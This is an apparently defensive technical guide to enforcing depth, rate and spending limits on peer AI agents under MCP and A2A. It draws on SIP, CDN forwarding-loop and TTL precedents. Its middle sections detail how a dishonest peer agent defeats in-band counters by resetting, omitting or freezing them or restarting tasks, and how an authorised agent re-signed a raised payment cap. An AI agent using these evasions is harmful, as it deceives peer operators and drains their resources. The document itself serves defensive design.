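# Enforcing interaction limits against dishonest or non-compliant peer agents

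## What a peer agent reports and what the receiver can check

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next steps towards a goal. It might search a database, run code, or ask a second agent to do part of the job. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software by the fact that they decide while running which tools to use and which other agents to work with. These choices are made during the task, so nobody can list in advance who will take part.

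Agents from different organisations need a shared format for these exchanges, and two open protocols are in wide use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools. A server publishes a list of tools, the agent's software calls one by name, and the server returns a result. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. The receiving agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file that describes its skills and gives its address. An incoming message usually opens a task, which the caller follows until it finishes or fails. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the receiving agent as opaque. The caller gets the card, a task identifier and the task's successive states, but cannot see the other agent's tools, memory or plan.

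An agent that accepts a task may delegate parts of it to other agents, which may do the same. One person's request can grow into a chain that crosses several companies, or into a tree if agents split the work. Each request can trigger paid model calls, and a loop can run until someone's budget runs out. Operators therefore agree on limits, but many of the figures they need to apply those limits come from the callers.

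### The scenario and its terms

A peer agent is an AI agent that another party runs and that exchanges requests with yours. Suppose your agent A plans business trips. A calls B, an honest agent that books hotels. B calls C, a dishonest agent that compares prices. C can then call A, because A also answers questions about travel dates. The parties have agreed on a depth limit of 5.

A hop is one agent passing a request to another, and a request's depth is the number of hops since the original request. If a user's request to A starts the chain, B receives its request at depth 1 and C at depth 2. When C calls A, that request has depth 3. The second time round the loop, B receives its request at depth 4 and C at depth 5. C's next call to A would have depth 6, which A refuses. If every agent counts honestly, A does the work twice before the limit breaks the loop.

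Volume is the number or cost of requests made in a period or on behalf of one original request. Fan-out is the number of further requests an agent sends for each request it receives. A depth limit alone controls volume only weakly. If every agent has fan-out *f* and the depth limit is *d*, one original request can cause *f* + *f*² + … + *f*^*d* further requests. At a limit of 5, a fan-out of 1 gives 5 requests, a fan-out of 3 gives 363, and a fan-out of 10 gives 111,110. A single uncounted hop can also add many requests, since with a fan-out of 3, a sixth level adds 729 to the 363.

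Loops also keep connections open. Ghumare points out that in A2A, a call that sends a message does not return until the task has ended or paused, unless the caller asks for an immediate reply. A may still be waiting for B when C's request comes in, and every further turn of the loop adds another set of open calls.

### What A observes, what peers report and what stays hidden

When A receives a request from C, A can observe some facts about it directly and has only C's report for others. Some facts don't reach A at all.

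| How A learns the fact | Examples | How far A can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| A observes it | Arrival time; message size; the credential the immediate sender used; earlier requests under that credential; what the request costs A; the calls A sends out | Fully, if A keeps its own records |
| A peer reports it | Depth; the origin of the chain; remaining budget; the agents earlier on the path; the name of the sender's software | Without further proof, only as far as A trusts every agent that handled the figure |
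| Nothing shows it | How many third parties C calls; whether C sells A's answer on; whether C also operates under other names | Not at all, without outside evidence |

The two basic tools for limiting traffic are boundary limits and in-band counters. An agent enforces a boundary limit on its own incoming and outgoing traffic, using only what it observes itself. An in-band counter is a depth or volume figure inside the message. Every agent on the path can read and rewrite it, so it counts as a report even when a trusted agent wrote the first value.

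When A authenticates a request, it observes only that the sender holds a certain credential. It does not learn who started the chain or whether two credentials belong to different owners. An A2A agent may also sign its Agent Card, which protects the card against tampering but has no bearing on how the agent counts interactions.

A cannot easily work out the depth of a request, even in a loop that A itself started. A sees its own call to B and the call it receives from C, but not B's call to C. To recognise C's request as a descendant of its own, A needs an identifier that both B and C pass on, but C can drop it. If C does, the request looks like a new one. Honest first requests also arrive without any history, so A cannot treat missing history as proof of cheating.

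### Limits in the MCP and A2A specifications

Neither protocol defines a depth counter in its core messages. In the current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, each request has a block of metadata. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists the reserved entries: the protocol version, the client's name and capabilities, settings for progress and logging, an identifier for subscriptions, and three fields for tracing a request through several programs. None of them records depth, hops or remaining budget. Developers can define an extra field under their own company's prefix, but a peer that doesn't support the field can't be expected to pass it on. The client's name is self-reported, and the specification advises against relying on it for security decisions.

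Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to "rate limit tool invocations", but it doesn't specify a number or a time period, and it lets implementers decide whose invocations to count. It recommends but does not require client-side timeouts.

The July revision also removed protocol-level sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so each request now stands alone and a server can no longer count by session. To link calls, a server issues an identifier and relies on the client to send it back. A caller can avoid that link by leaving the identifier out, so the authenticated credential is a better basis for a limit. Request counts can also overstate an honest caller's activity, because the client must resend a request under a new number whenever a response stream breaks. The same revision makes enforcement easier in one way. The Agentic AI Foundation,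 which now houses both protocols, notes that new mandatory headers let a gateway in front of the server apply rate limits without opening the message body.

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026. An A2A message can hold identifiers for itself, its task and its context, along with free-form metadata, but again there is no depth field. The context identifier groups related tasks, but A cannot rely on it to track a chain because an agent may decline a context identifier that a caller supplies. The rate-limiting requirement is weaker than in MCP. Agents *should* limit rates on all operations, and they may set different limits for different users. An agent can list its limits in an extended version of its card shown only to authenticated callers.

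A2A lets an agent declare an extension, mark it as required, and reject any client that does not declare support for it. A group of operators could use this to add the missing depth counter, which would exclude peers whose software does not support it. It would do little about C, because peers also report their own support, and C can declare it and then write any number in the counter.

Software libraries do not necessarily enforce limits on peer agents. A2A's *Security Guide* for its .NET development kit makes the application's author responsible for authentication, rate limiting and caps on simultaneous connections. A developer who installs the kit and adds nothing has a working agent with no rate limit.

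### Where the IETF work stands

On 23 July 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises HTTP, held a meeting in Vienna called agentproto on whether to form a working group on agent protocols. According to the draft minutes (IETF, 2026), participants favoured forming one by 154 to 51 in a show of hands, but rejected the proposed initial scope by 124 to 38. Only 42 people said they would implement the resulting protocols, while 28 said they would not and 40 had no opinion. None of these counts was binding. The meeting ended without an agreed charter, and the organisers sent the scope back to a mailing list for revision, so the charter's current text may differ from the July version.

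Limits came up only in passing. Two presenters from Huawei listed loop detection among the requirements for a proposed session layer, which would keep track of context across a long interaction. In the meeting's chat, Brian Trammell observed that services in a closed environment already attach a trace identifier to each call so that engineers can follow it, and that this does not work in open environments. His remark applies to MCP's tracing fields. Inside one company, they can reveal a loop quickly because every program passes them on. Between A and C, they are in-band data like any other. Mark Nottingham asked why building context management into the protocol would be better than handling it at the endpoints. That is a fair question about limits, because an endpoint can already enforce a boundary limit without anyone's agreement.

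In a more detailed draft from August 2026, Reddy and colleagues call for a protocol that lets a receiver detect and reject a chain containing a cycle, such as one that already includes the receiver's own identifier. They also call for a verifiable record that attributes each change in a request to the hop that made it, and for a way for agents to publish their rate limits. Cycle detection would catch C's call to A if A's identifier is still in the chain when the call arrives. It would not stop a chain of twenty different agents, which is what a depth limit is for. The draft is a statement of requirements by individual participants, not an IETF standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it.

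Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation and the ITU-T among the other bodies working on parts of AI standardization. Even if one of them settles on a depth field, A would probably still meet deployed peers that lack it for years.

### Three kinds of peer that break limits

A peer is non-compliant if it breaks an agreed limit for any reason, including a bug or missing support. The reason matters to A because it determines which defences work.

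Some peers are honest but faulty. Their operators mean to comply, but their software miscounts. It may drop metadata it does not recognise, fail to increment the counter before forwarding, or reset it to zero after a restart. These bugs can make the count too high or too low, and a bug in a retry loop can do great damage. But the error tends to repeat in the same form, which makes it easy to diagnose, and an operator who hears about it has good reason to fix it.

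Indifferent peers have never implemented the limit, or have switched it off because it slowed them down. They forward requests with no counter or with an unchanged one, and they keep sending after a refusal. They aren't trying to deceive anyone, but a clear refusal still disrupts their work, which may be enough to get their operators' attention.

Many websites publish a robots.txt file asking automated visitors to avoid certain pages or slow down, a limit that indifferent software can ignore in this way. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler may never read the file, so a site that needs the limit to hold has to block or slow the crawler at its own server. Web crawlers are an imperfect stand-in for peer agents, because a crawler usually has no contract with the site it visits, while B and C may want A's business next month. But if A does nothing to enforce an agreed depth limit, that limit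 also binds only the peers whose operators chose to support it.

A dishonest peer misreports on purpose and adapts to the defence. C can leave the counter out, reset it to zero, or choose any value that A will accept. If A starts refusing requests without a counter, C adds one. If A grows suspicious of a counter that always reads 1, C sends a mixture of 2s and 3s. C learns a little more about A's threshold from each refusal and can try again under another name.

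A cannot tell these peers apart on the first request, because any of them might omit the number or report an implausibly low one. Requiring a counter is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and exposes faulty and indifferent peers, although a peer like C can pass the check by making up a plausible number.

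## Why counters carried in the message fail against a dishonest hop

Operators who want a depth limit can put either a counter or a list of visited agents in the message. The counter is simpler. The agent that starts the chain begins with 5, every agent subtracts one before it forwards the request, and an agent that holds 0 may not forward. With a list, each agent adds its own identifier before forwarding, and a receiver that finds itself already on the list refuses the request. The length of the list also gives the depth, so operators can apply the limit of 5 to it too.

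In the running scenario, A forwards the request to B with a counter of 4, B to C with 3, C to A with 2, A to B with 1, and B to C with 0. C may not forward a request whose counter is 0, so the request stops after 5 forwards. The list stops it sooner, on the third forward, because C's call to A arrives with the entries A, B and C, and A finds its own name.

Stopping sooner can be a drawback. C may have an ordinary reason to ask A about travel dates while working on a job that began at A. A strict list check blocks that call, but a falling number allows it.

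### Four ways to defeat the count

The table follows the falling number through the loop when C counts honestly and when it doesn't.

| What C does | A→B | B→C | C→A | A→B | B→C | C→A | A→B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts honestly | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | | | Stops after 5 forwards |
| Resets the number, or restarts the task as a new request | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Never stops |
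| Omits the number, and A assumes a new chain | 4 | 3 | none | 4 | 3 | none | 4 | Never stops |
| Forwards the number unchanged | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Stops after 7 forwards |

**Reset.** C should send A a 2 but sends a 4, which is what A would receive from any honest agent that had just started a new chain. A and B subtract correctly on every lap, and neither receives a value that breaks the rule. If the agents use a list, C erases the entries for A and B before it calls A.

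Protecting the message against tampering doesn't help if C is entitled to write in it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes an A2A workflow in which four agents handled a medical reimbursement capped at EUR 120. The hospital's agent was a legitimate participant and held the key that all the agents used to protect the authorisation record. In one test, it raised the cap to EUR 9,000, recomputed the protective code, and passed the next agent's checks. C could raise a depth counter in the same way.

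**Omission.** If C leaves the counter out, the outcome depends on A's rule for missing counters. The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), which sets up internet phone calls, has a falling counter named Max-Forwards. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) says that a device receiving a request without this counter creates a new one, normally set to 70. This keeps old equipment working, but it also means that leaving out the counter resets the count.

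Honest peers are more likely to omit a counter than to falsify one, even inside one company's system. Amazon's Lambda, a cloud service that runs small programs in response to events, has loop detection on by default. It keeps a count in a tracing header and stops a chain after 16 invocations, but the count rises only if the customer's program sends its events through a recent enough version of Amazon's development kit (AWS, 2026). If Amazon can have this problem with its own customers, A should expect it often from peers it doesn't know.

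**Refusing to change the value** does less damage in the scenario. A and B still subtract two from the number on every lap, so the loop ends after 7 forwards, and A does the work three times instead of the two that honest counting would allow. The damage becomes serious if C passes the request among many agents of its own, because a chain of agents that never subtract can be any length. A list of names holds up better here because A will still find its own name even if C leaves itself off.

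**C can restart the task as a new request.** It reads the task and writes to A in its own name, as if its own user had come up with the idea. This may not even break a rule. In A2A, as Donno and colleagues point out, each downstream interaction is a new request with the intermediary as its direct caller, so a restart looks to A like any other delegation. Limits tied to a conversation have the same weakness. The A2A settings in Nous Research's *A2A (Agent-to-Agent)* include a default cap of 5 turns per context, meant to stop two agents from answering each other forever, but a peer can get another 5 by opening a new context.

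Telephone operators have had years of trouble with honest devices that restart the count. Some SIP devices, known as back-to-back user agents, accept a call on one side and place a new call on the other. The second call is formally new, so the device could give it a new Max-Forwards value without violating the standard. Kaplan and Pascual report that this produced unbounded loops "numerous times", usually after a configuration mistake, and that some of the loops caused outages. Vendors tried to detect loops in other ways, such as counting the open requests between the same two addresses. These methods were fragile because nobody could say how many repeats were too many and other devices on the path interfered. The 2014 standard therefore has such devices copy the old value and subtract one.

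An AI agent is more like these devices than like a simple forwarder, because it reads a request, decides what to do, and composes a different request to another recipient. Unless a developer has written code to carry the counter across, the counter restarts with the new request.

### The 2016 study of forwarding loops

Web companies had the same problem a decade ago. A content delivery network (CDN) is a company whose servers answer web requests for its customers' sites. If a server has no copy of the requested page, it forwards the request to an address the customer chose. A customer can choose the address of a second CDN and set the second CDN to forward requests to the first, and the two will then pass a request back and forth.

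In *Forwarding-Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks* (2016), Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested 16 providers that offered free or trial accounts, 11 of which required only an email address to sign up. To learn how each provider detected loops, the researchers connected it in a loop with their own server. If requests kept circulating only when their server removed or altered a particular header (a labelled line at the top of a web request), they concluded that the provider relied on that header.

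Nine of the 16 providers had loop-detection headers. Akamai and Tencent counted hops, apparently up to maximums of 12 and 6. The other seven looked for a name, an address or some other mark that they had added on an earlier pass. These headers protected each of the nine providers from loops that stayed among its own servers.

The nine methods that content delivery networks used to detect forwarding loops failed when a loop crossed from one company to another. Alibaba, CloudFront and Level3 relied on Via, a standard header in which each forwarding server records itself. CDN77, CDNlion, CDN.net and CDNsun reset Via whenever they forwarded a request, so the first three providers could not detect a loop that passed through any of these four. MaxCDN let its customers delete any header, which was enough to defeat all nine methods.

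The researchers then joined CloudFlare, CDN77, MaxCDN and their own server in a loop. Their server waited 0.6 seconds before passing each request on, to keep the load small, and they set MaxCDN to delete every header that was used to detect loops or that grew with each pass. They sent one request, which circulated for more than 5 hours and passed through their server 17,266 times. No limit stopped it, and it ended only when CloudFlare could no longer connect to their server, apparently because of a network fault.

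Header size limits and timeouts might have ended the loop earlier as a side effect. Most CDNs add text to a request as they forward it, and all of them reject requests with oversized headers. When the researchers ran a loop on a single machine with the web server Nginx, the size limit stopped it after 511 turns, in about a tenth of a second. Without the limit, the loop ran 28,231 turns in 5 seconds and used up the machine's network ports. Timeouts can also end a loop if every server closes its outgoing connection when the incoming one closes. CDN77 left its outgoing connection open, so the request continued.

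CloudFront automatically resent a request if it had no answer after 30 seconds, and again after 60, and each retry started another loop. In one test, a single 376-byte request had become 3,096 requests by the time the researchers shut the loop down after 156 seconds. An agent that retries a slow peer could cause the same growth.

Loops can also multiply responses. In an attack that Chen and colleagues named dam flooding, they let three small requests circulate between CDN77 and a test server, then redirected the loops to a server that returned a large file. The file travelled back around the loop once for each time the requests had gone around, and about 3 MB of traffic from the attacker's side became 224 MB at the test server. In a separate experiment, they sent a compressed file that a CDN unpacked on the way, and the traffic grew about 17,000-fold.

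The providers in this study were all honest. The attacker was a customer using settings the companies offered, and each company's header failed because another company altered it. Baidu told the researchers that it had already seen a few real attacks of this kind and had added its own header, but had not foreseen that other CDNs could undo the protection. C is better placed than that customer because C runs one of the hops and doesn't need a loophole in anyone's settings.

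### From Via to CDN-Loop

The study proposed defences that one provider could adopt alone, as well as a single loop-detection header for the whole industry. The header took three years to arrive. *Forwarding Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks* (Wassermann, 2016), a vulnerability notice from the CERT Coordination Center, recorded that the CDNs were meanwhile each devising their own countermeasures.

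Cloudflare first tried to prevent request loops with the Via header. In *Preventing Malicious Request Loops*, a post on the company's blog, Sullivan asked every provider to add its name to Via, refuse requests that already contained that name, and stop customers from editing the header. Sullivan warned that one provider that ignored these rules would leave all the others open to attack. The plan failed because many web servers don't compress their responses if a request contains Via. According to Cloudflare's *Preventing Request Loops Using CDN-Loop* (2019), around 8% of its enterprise customers had compression problems, and it switched the protection off shortly after introducing it.

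Engineers from Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare then designed a header only for detecting loops, so that other uses wouldn't interfere. Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan (2019) defined it in RFC 8586, an IETF standard. Each CDN adds its identifier to the CDN-Loop header when it forwards a request, and checks for that identifier in the requests it receives. A CDN that follows the standard doesn't let customers change or remove the header.

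Ludin and colleagues do not claim that the standard stops a dishonest hop. They warn that any client can generate the header and that "its contents cannot be trusted". Detection works only if every intermediary preserves the header, so a CDN that lets customers remove it can still be used to attack the others. Ludin and colleagues mention that a CDN could sign the contents, but they do not define how.

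CDN-Loop is still useful against accidents and against customers who have no control over the hops. Envoy is an open-source proxy that companies put in front of their services. Envoy's *CDN-Loop header* describes a filter that counts how often the operator's own identifier appears and refuses the request if the count exceeds an allowance. Otherwise, the filter adds the identifier again and passes the request on. The default allowance is 0, but some operators need to raise it because a request can legitimately pass through the same network twice. Cloudflare gives the example of customers' programs that run on its servers and send their own requests. With an allowance of 1, A could answer C's question about travel dates and still refuse the request the next time it looped back.

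### An honest depth count does not bound volume

Even if C is honest and every number is correct, a fan-out of 3 with a depth limit of 5 still allows 363 requests, each at a permitted depth. The last level accounts for 243 of them, so a limit of 4 would cut the total to 120. An agent that receives one of the 243 cannot tell from the counter that the other 242 exist.

SIP has had this problem on a much larger scale. A SIP proxy may fork a call, forwarding it to several destinations at once so that someone's desk phone and mobile both ring. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that needs only four accounts, two on each of two proxies. Each account forwards its calls to both accounts on the other proxy. Both proxies subtract one from Max-Forwards at every hop, as the standard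 requires, but one call still becomes two, then four, then eight, until the counter reaches 0. With the recommended starting value of 70, the attack produces 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, or about 2.4 × 10²¹.

Engineers tried the attack at an interoperability test, using more than two proxies and a Max-Forwards of no more than 20. The proxies flooded one another with requests for several hours before the test ended. A few rebooted during the test and rejoined the attack when they came back up. Sparks and colleagues extrapolated from those hours to estimate that the single call would have taken just under 10 days to finish, or 3 trillion years if Max-Forwards had started at 70.

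The first remedy was to require every proxy that forks a call to check for loops. In the recommended method, the proxy stores a short code next to its own entry in the list of proxies visited. It computes the code from the details that decide where the call goes next. When a call returns, the proxy computes the code again and rejects the call as a loop if the code matches. If the code differs, the call has returned for a new reason and may continue. A could use the same idea to distinguish C's question about travel dates from a repeat of the original task, but an AI agent can phrase the same task in many ways, and a code computed from the wording would miss most rewordings.

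The loop check cuts the four-account attack to 14 requests, but an attacker with more accounts can delay the first repeat. If ten accounts each forward to all ten, one call causes 9,864,100 requests even when every proxy checks for loops, because millions of routes through the ten accounts visit none of them twice. Cycle detection would leave agents exposed in the same way if C had many partners to call.

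Sparks and colleagues therefore added a second number, Max-Breadth, which limits how many branches of a request can be active at the same time. A proxy that receives a request with a Max-Breadth of 60 and forwards it to two places might give each of them 30. When a branch finishes, its share becomes available again, so the total number of requests has no cap. The limit only slows the attack, which gives operators more time to notice it. Never returning the shares would have capped the total, but the designers rejected that version because they expected it to break existing systems. Both versions carry the number in the message, where a dishonest proxy can rewrite it.

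### Why the time-to-live check resists forgery

One counter carried in the message is very hard to forge. Every internet packet has a time-to-live field (TTL) with a maximum value of 255, and each router that forwards the packet subtracts one. *The Generalized TTL Security Mechanism (GTSM)* (Gill, Heasley and colleagues, 2007, RFC 5082) uses this field to protect routers that exchange control messages with a directly connected neighbour. Both neighbours send these messages with a TTL of 255, and each can discard any that arrive with less. If there are three routers between an attacker and its target, the attacker's packets arrive with a TTL of at most 252. The attacker can start with a lower TTL to seem further away, but it can't make itself seem closer because the field can't hold a number above 255.

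The check depends on Gill and colleagues' assumption that every router on the path subtracts properly and that none has been compromised. This is usually reasonable on the internet, because the attacker doesn't run those routers. In an agent chain, the dishonest party, C, is itself one of the hops that should subtract, and no honest agent stands between C and A to correct C's number. If an honest agent D did stand between them, it would subtract one from whatever C wrote, so A would get some idea of its distance from C. But A would still know nothing about the hops before C, which are the ones C wants to hide.

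RFC 5082 also accounts for tunnels, in which one packet travels inside another. Routers along the tunnel subtract only from the outer packet's counter, so the inner packet's counter can still be 255 after many hops. C achieves much the same result by putting an old task inside a new request.

Routers that work perfectly still can't prevent loops among the programs that use them. In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) looked for servers that reply to an error message with another error message, and identified about 296,000 vulnerable ones, including domain name and time servers. An attacker can start a loop between two such servers with one forged packet, and they will exchange errors indefinitely. Each reply is a new packet with a new TTL, so the TTL never runs out and the routers don't stop the loop. A depth limit for agents has to count a chain of separate messages, each caused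 by the one before, while a TTL counts only the hops of a single packet.

### What to do when the counter is missing or implausible

A still needs a rule for requests with no usable counter. The most generous rule is to treat each one as the start of a new chain, as SIP does when it adds a Max-Forwards value of 70 to a request that lacks one. This doesn't affect honest newcomers, but it lets C keep a loop going forever by leaving the counter out.

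A could reject requests that arrive without a depth counter. A sample Microsoft policy for A2A servers similarly requires trust metadata in every request. But MCP and A2A currently have no depth field, so A would turn away almost everyone outside its own circle of partners, including honest peers. It would also refuse legitimate requests from B whenever a program earlier on the path had dropped the counter. Some honest operators also hide the count deliberately. Kaplan and Pascual mention SIP devices that reset their counters so that outsiders can't see how many hops a call has made. If A rejects a request, its error message should name the missing field so that an operator who wants to comply can fix the problem.

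Alternatively, A could treat a request with no depth number as though it had already reached the maximum depth of 5. A may then answer from its own resources but may not call anyone else. If C omits the number, A doesn't call B and the loop ends on the third forward. An honest peer still gets an answer about travel dates, but if it asks for a whole trip with a hotel, it gets an incomplete plan. A should explain why the plan is incomplete, because otherwise the peer may mistake the gap for a temporary fault and try again.

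A's third option is to accept the request under a stricter quota. Microsoft's sample policy allows each source agent 30 requests a minute, and Nous Research's default is 60 for each identity. A might allow 30 a minute to peers that send a counter and 5 to peers that don't. C's loop passes through A once per lap, so it could make at most 5 laps a minute under one identity. Honest peers that send no counter can still use the full service, but more slowly. The quota limits those that send requests in bursts the most, since they can reach it even when a peer that spreads the same daily total evenly would not.

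Implausible numbers are easier to deal with. If a peer sends a 50 where the highest honest value is 4, A can replace it with a 4. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for secure communication between agents, limits delegation depth in the same way. It uses the smaller of the system's own ceiling and the requested depth, so a request can lower the limit but never raise it. SIP proxies likewise overwrite a Max-Breadth that exceeds their own maximum. Capping the number this way hurts only those honest peers that have agreed on a higher limit among themselves. A can treat a number as missing if it is negative or contradicts the list of agents in the same message.

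Assuming the maximum and also applying a quota is probably the best default for an agent that deals with strangers. This breaks the resource-intensive loops and still lets an honest newcomer do simple business. But C can still send a counter of 4, which passes every check described here. A should therefore set even its normal quota, which applies to peers with plausible counters, low enough that it could handle the load if all the counters were false.

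## Setting limits at your own boundary

A limit that holds even when every counter is false has to rest on what A observes for itself. A can build such a limit from five checks, in this order:

1. Authenticate the sender.
2. Charge the request to the sender's quota before working on it.
3. Refuse the request if the sender already has too many tasks open.
4. Cap the outgoing requests that this request may cause.
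5. Cap total spending across all peers.

### The five checks in practice

A must authenticate callers before it can hold each one to a quota. Lin (2026), in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, explains that an A2A server must authenticate incoming requests by ordinary web methods, such as an API key. C's signed Agent Card can't replace this step, because the signature covers only the card, not the request. Lin, who writes for the gateway vendor API7, describes a gateway that authenticates the caller, checks that the caller may use the account it names, applies the rate limit, and only then forwards the request. The account check matters for quotas because an A2A request can name a customer or workspace in a "tenant" field, and the caller can put any value there. If A counted requests by tenant alone, C could get a fresh quota by changing that value.

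A has to deduct each request from C's quota before starting the work. If A waited until the work was complete, C could send a hundred requests while the first was still running, and all of them would pass the check because the quota would not have changed yet. A must also check the quota and deduct from it in a single indivisible step, or two simultaneous requests can both use the last unit. Muruaga (2026) proposes such a design in *Bounded Agents*. Software outside the language model keeps a budget for each session and updates it before each action runs. The budget has ceilings on delegation depth, irreversible effects, compute cost and three other quantities. The design assumes that nobody has compromised that software, which is reasonable for A's own servers but not for C's.

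A doesn't know what a language model's answer will cost until the model has written it. A can deduct the longest answer it allows from the peer's quota, then return the unused part. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Token Based Rate Limit Policy* describes a gateway that counts the tokens in both requests and responses. Tokens are the word fragments that providers usually bill by, so counting them tracks cost better than counting calls. But under a similar MuleSoft policy, the gateway lets a request through whenever any quota remains, so a peer with one token left could still get a very long answer.

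**Open tasks** need their own cap because a rate limit doesn't control how long tasks last. At 30 requests a minute, tasks that take ten minutes each leave about 300 open at once. If agent A allows agent C ten open tasks, it should refuse the eleventh rather than queue it. When A is waiting for B, B for C, and C for A, none of them can finish if C's request sits in A's queue until an earlier task finishes. A also needs a time limit on each task, and should cancel the calls it made for that task when the time runs out.

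**Outgoing requests** make A part of the loop as well as a victim of it. Planning a trip might take one call to B and one retry, so A could allow two outgoing requests for each incoming one. The code that sends requests should enforce this cap because, as Muruaga points out, a rule in the model's prompt is only an instruction, which other text can override.

Developers can get such a cap wrong even without an attacker. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool with no effective limit. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, and the scanner may have missed others. In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as its replies asked for another web search, and each call included a longer message history. The code had a break command, but it ended only an inner loop. Most of the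 popular frameworks offer an iteration limit, which helps only if it covers the path that repeats. A's retries, tool calls and calls to other agents should therefore all count toward the same cap.

A can also restrict where its outgoing requests go. In their study of CDN loops, Chen and colleagues suggested that a provider could refuse to forward requests to other CDNs. Cloudflare mentioned a narrower rule to them, which would reject requests coming from one CDN and going to another. The equivalent for A is to treat every request from C as if it had already reached the maximum depth, regardless of its counter. Such rules would require CDNs to keep an accurate list of one another's addresses, and would prevent customers from chaining two providers even when they had good reasons to do so.

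A needs a shared limit on **total spending** as well as individual quotas, because the quotas can add up to more than A can afford. For example, a hundred peers with quotas of 30 requests a minute could send 3,000 a minute when A can pay for only 1,000. An attacker could use up the shared limit and force A to refuse everyone, so A should reserve part of it for its own users and for established partners such as B, and keep each stranger's quota to a small share of the rest.

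### The token bucket

The usual way to implement a quota is a token bucket. These tokens are permits, not the language-model tokens that providers bill for. C's bucket holds at most *b* tokens and starts full. A adds tokens at a steady rate *r* until the bucket is full. Each request takes one token, and A refuses the request if none is left.

Over any period of length *T*, A can admit at most *b* + *rT* requests from C. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens at the start of the period and gains at most *rT* during it, and each admitted request uses one. With a capacity *b* of 20 tokens and a refill rate *r* of 30 tokens a minute, A can admit at most 20 + 30 × 60 = 1,820 requests in an hour.

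This calculation doesn't use the depth that C claims, so C's request takes one token whether C writes a 1, a 4 or nothing at all. In a loop, the task takes another token from C's bucket each time it returns to A under C's credential, so it can go round at most 1,820 times an hour. If A gives peers without a counter a smaller bucket, with a capacity of 5 and a refill rate of 5 a minute, the maximum falls to 305.

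The capacity lets an honest peer send a short burst, while the refill rate determines the long-run total. Because the bucket keeps refilling, it never blocks a peer permanently, and the one in this example would admit up to 43,220 requests in a day. A slow loop could run for weeks without emptying it. A second bucket with a capacity of 500 and a refill rate of 500 a day would hold C to 1,000 requests in any 24 hours. A can also deduct several tokens for a resource-intensive request, in which case the formula limits total resource use.

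Some gateways use fixed windows instead. In the MuleSoft policy that admits requests while any quota remains, a window starts with the first request, and the peer gets a new quota when the next window starts. C could open a window with one small request, use the rest of its quota just before the window ends, and use the next quota right after. A would briefly handle nearly twice the traffic it had planned for. A token bucket has no window boundary, and its capacity directly sets the largest burst.

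### How much work a loop can add

Suppose that A has no fixed quota and refuses a random share of C's requests instead. Each request that A admits leads to one call to B, B makes one call to C, and C sends several requests back to A. Let *g* be the average number of those that A admits. One request then causes *g* more on the next lap, *g*² on the lap after that, and so on. If *g* is below 1, the average total, including the first request, is

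1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*).

If *g* is 1 or more, the sum has no finite value.

If C has a fan-out of 3 and A admits 30% of its requests, *g* is 0.9 and A handles 10 requests on average. If A admits 20%, *g* falls to 0.6 and the average to 2.5, so cutting the admission rate by a third cuts A's work by three quarters. At 30%, *g* is close enough to the threshold that some chains are much longer than average. If A decides on each request independently, the standard deviation at that rate is about 25 requests.

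A fixed percentage works only if C's fan-out stays the same, and C can change it at will.

| C's fan-out | *g* if A admits 30% | Average total | *g* if A admits 20% | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | No finite average | 0.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | No finite average | 1.0 | No finite average |

If A admits 20% of requests, C needs a fan-out of only 5 to reach the threshold. If A cuts admissions to 1%, C needs to send 100 requests, which a program can easily do. The same rule also makes A reject 99% of any honest peer's requests, even when A has spare capacity.

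With a token bucket, A admits a smaller share of C's requests as C sends more. If C sends 3,000 requests a minute, A admits 30 a minute in the long run, or 1%. If C sends 30,000, A still admits 30. A also caps its outgoing requests at two for each request it admits, so C can cause A to make at most 3,640 calls an hour, whatever C's fan-out is.

Each refusal uses some of agent A's resources, because A has to check a credential and send an answer. A gateway in front of the agent should do both, so that a refused request never reaches the language model.

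### Recognising a task that comes back

A quota slows a loop without identifying it. If A can recognise its own task when C sends it back, A can stop the loop on the first pass and keep serving C's other requests.

The simplest method is a return tag. A adds a long random value to each request it sends and stores the value with the task. If B copies the tag into its request to C, and C copies it into a request back to A, A can look up which task the request came from. A can then refuse the request or count it against the original task's budget. C can't guess a tag it hasn't seen. To avoid storing a list, A can compute each tag from the task's number with a secret key and check the tag when it returns.

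In A2A, an extension could carry the tag in the message's metadata. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cites A2A's guidance that developers should treat extension data from an outside party as untrusted input and never let an extension bypass the agent's main security controls. A valid tag should therefore only tighten the limits on a request. If a tag got a peer better treatment, C would collect tags and attach them to all its requests. C could also attach an old tag to unrelated requests to use up another task's budget, so tags should expire when their task ends.

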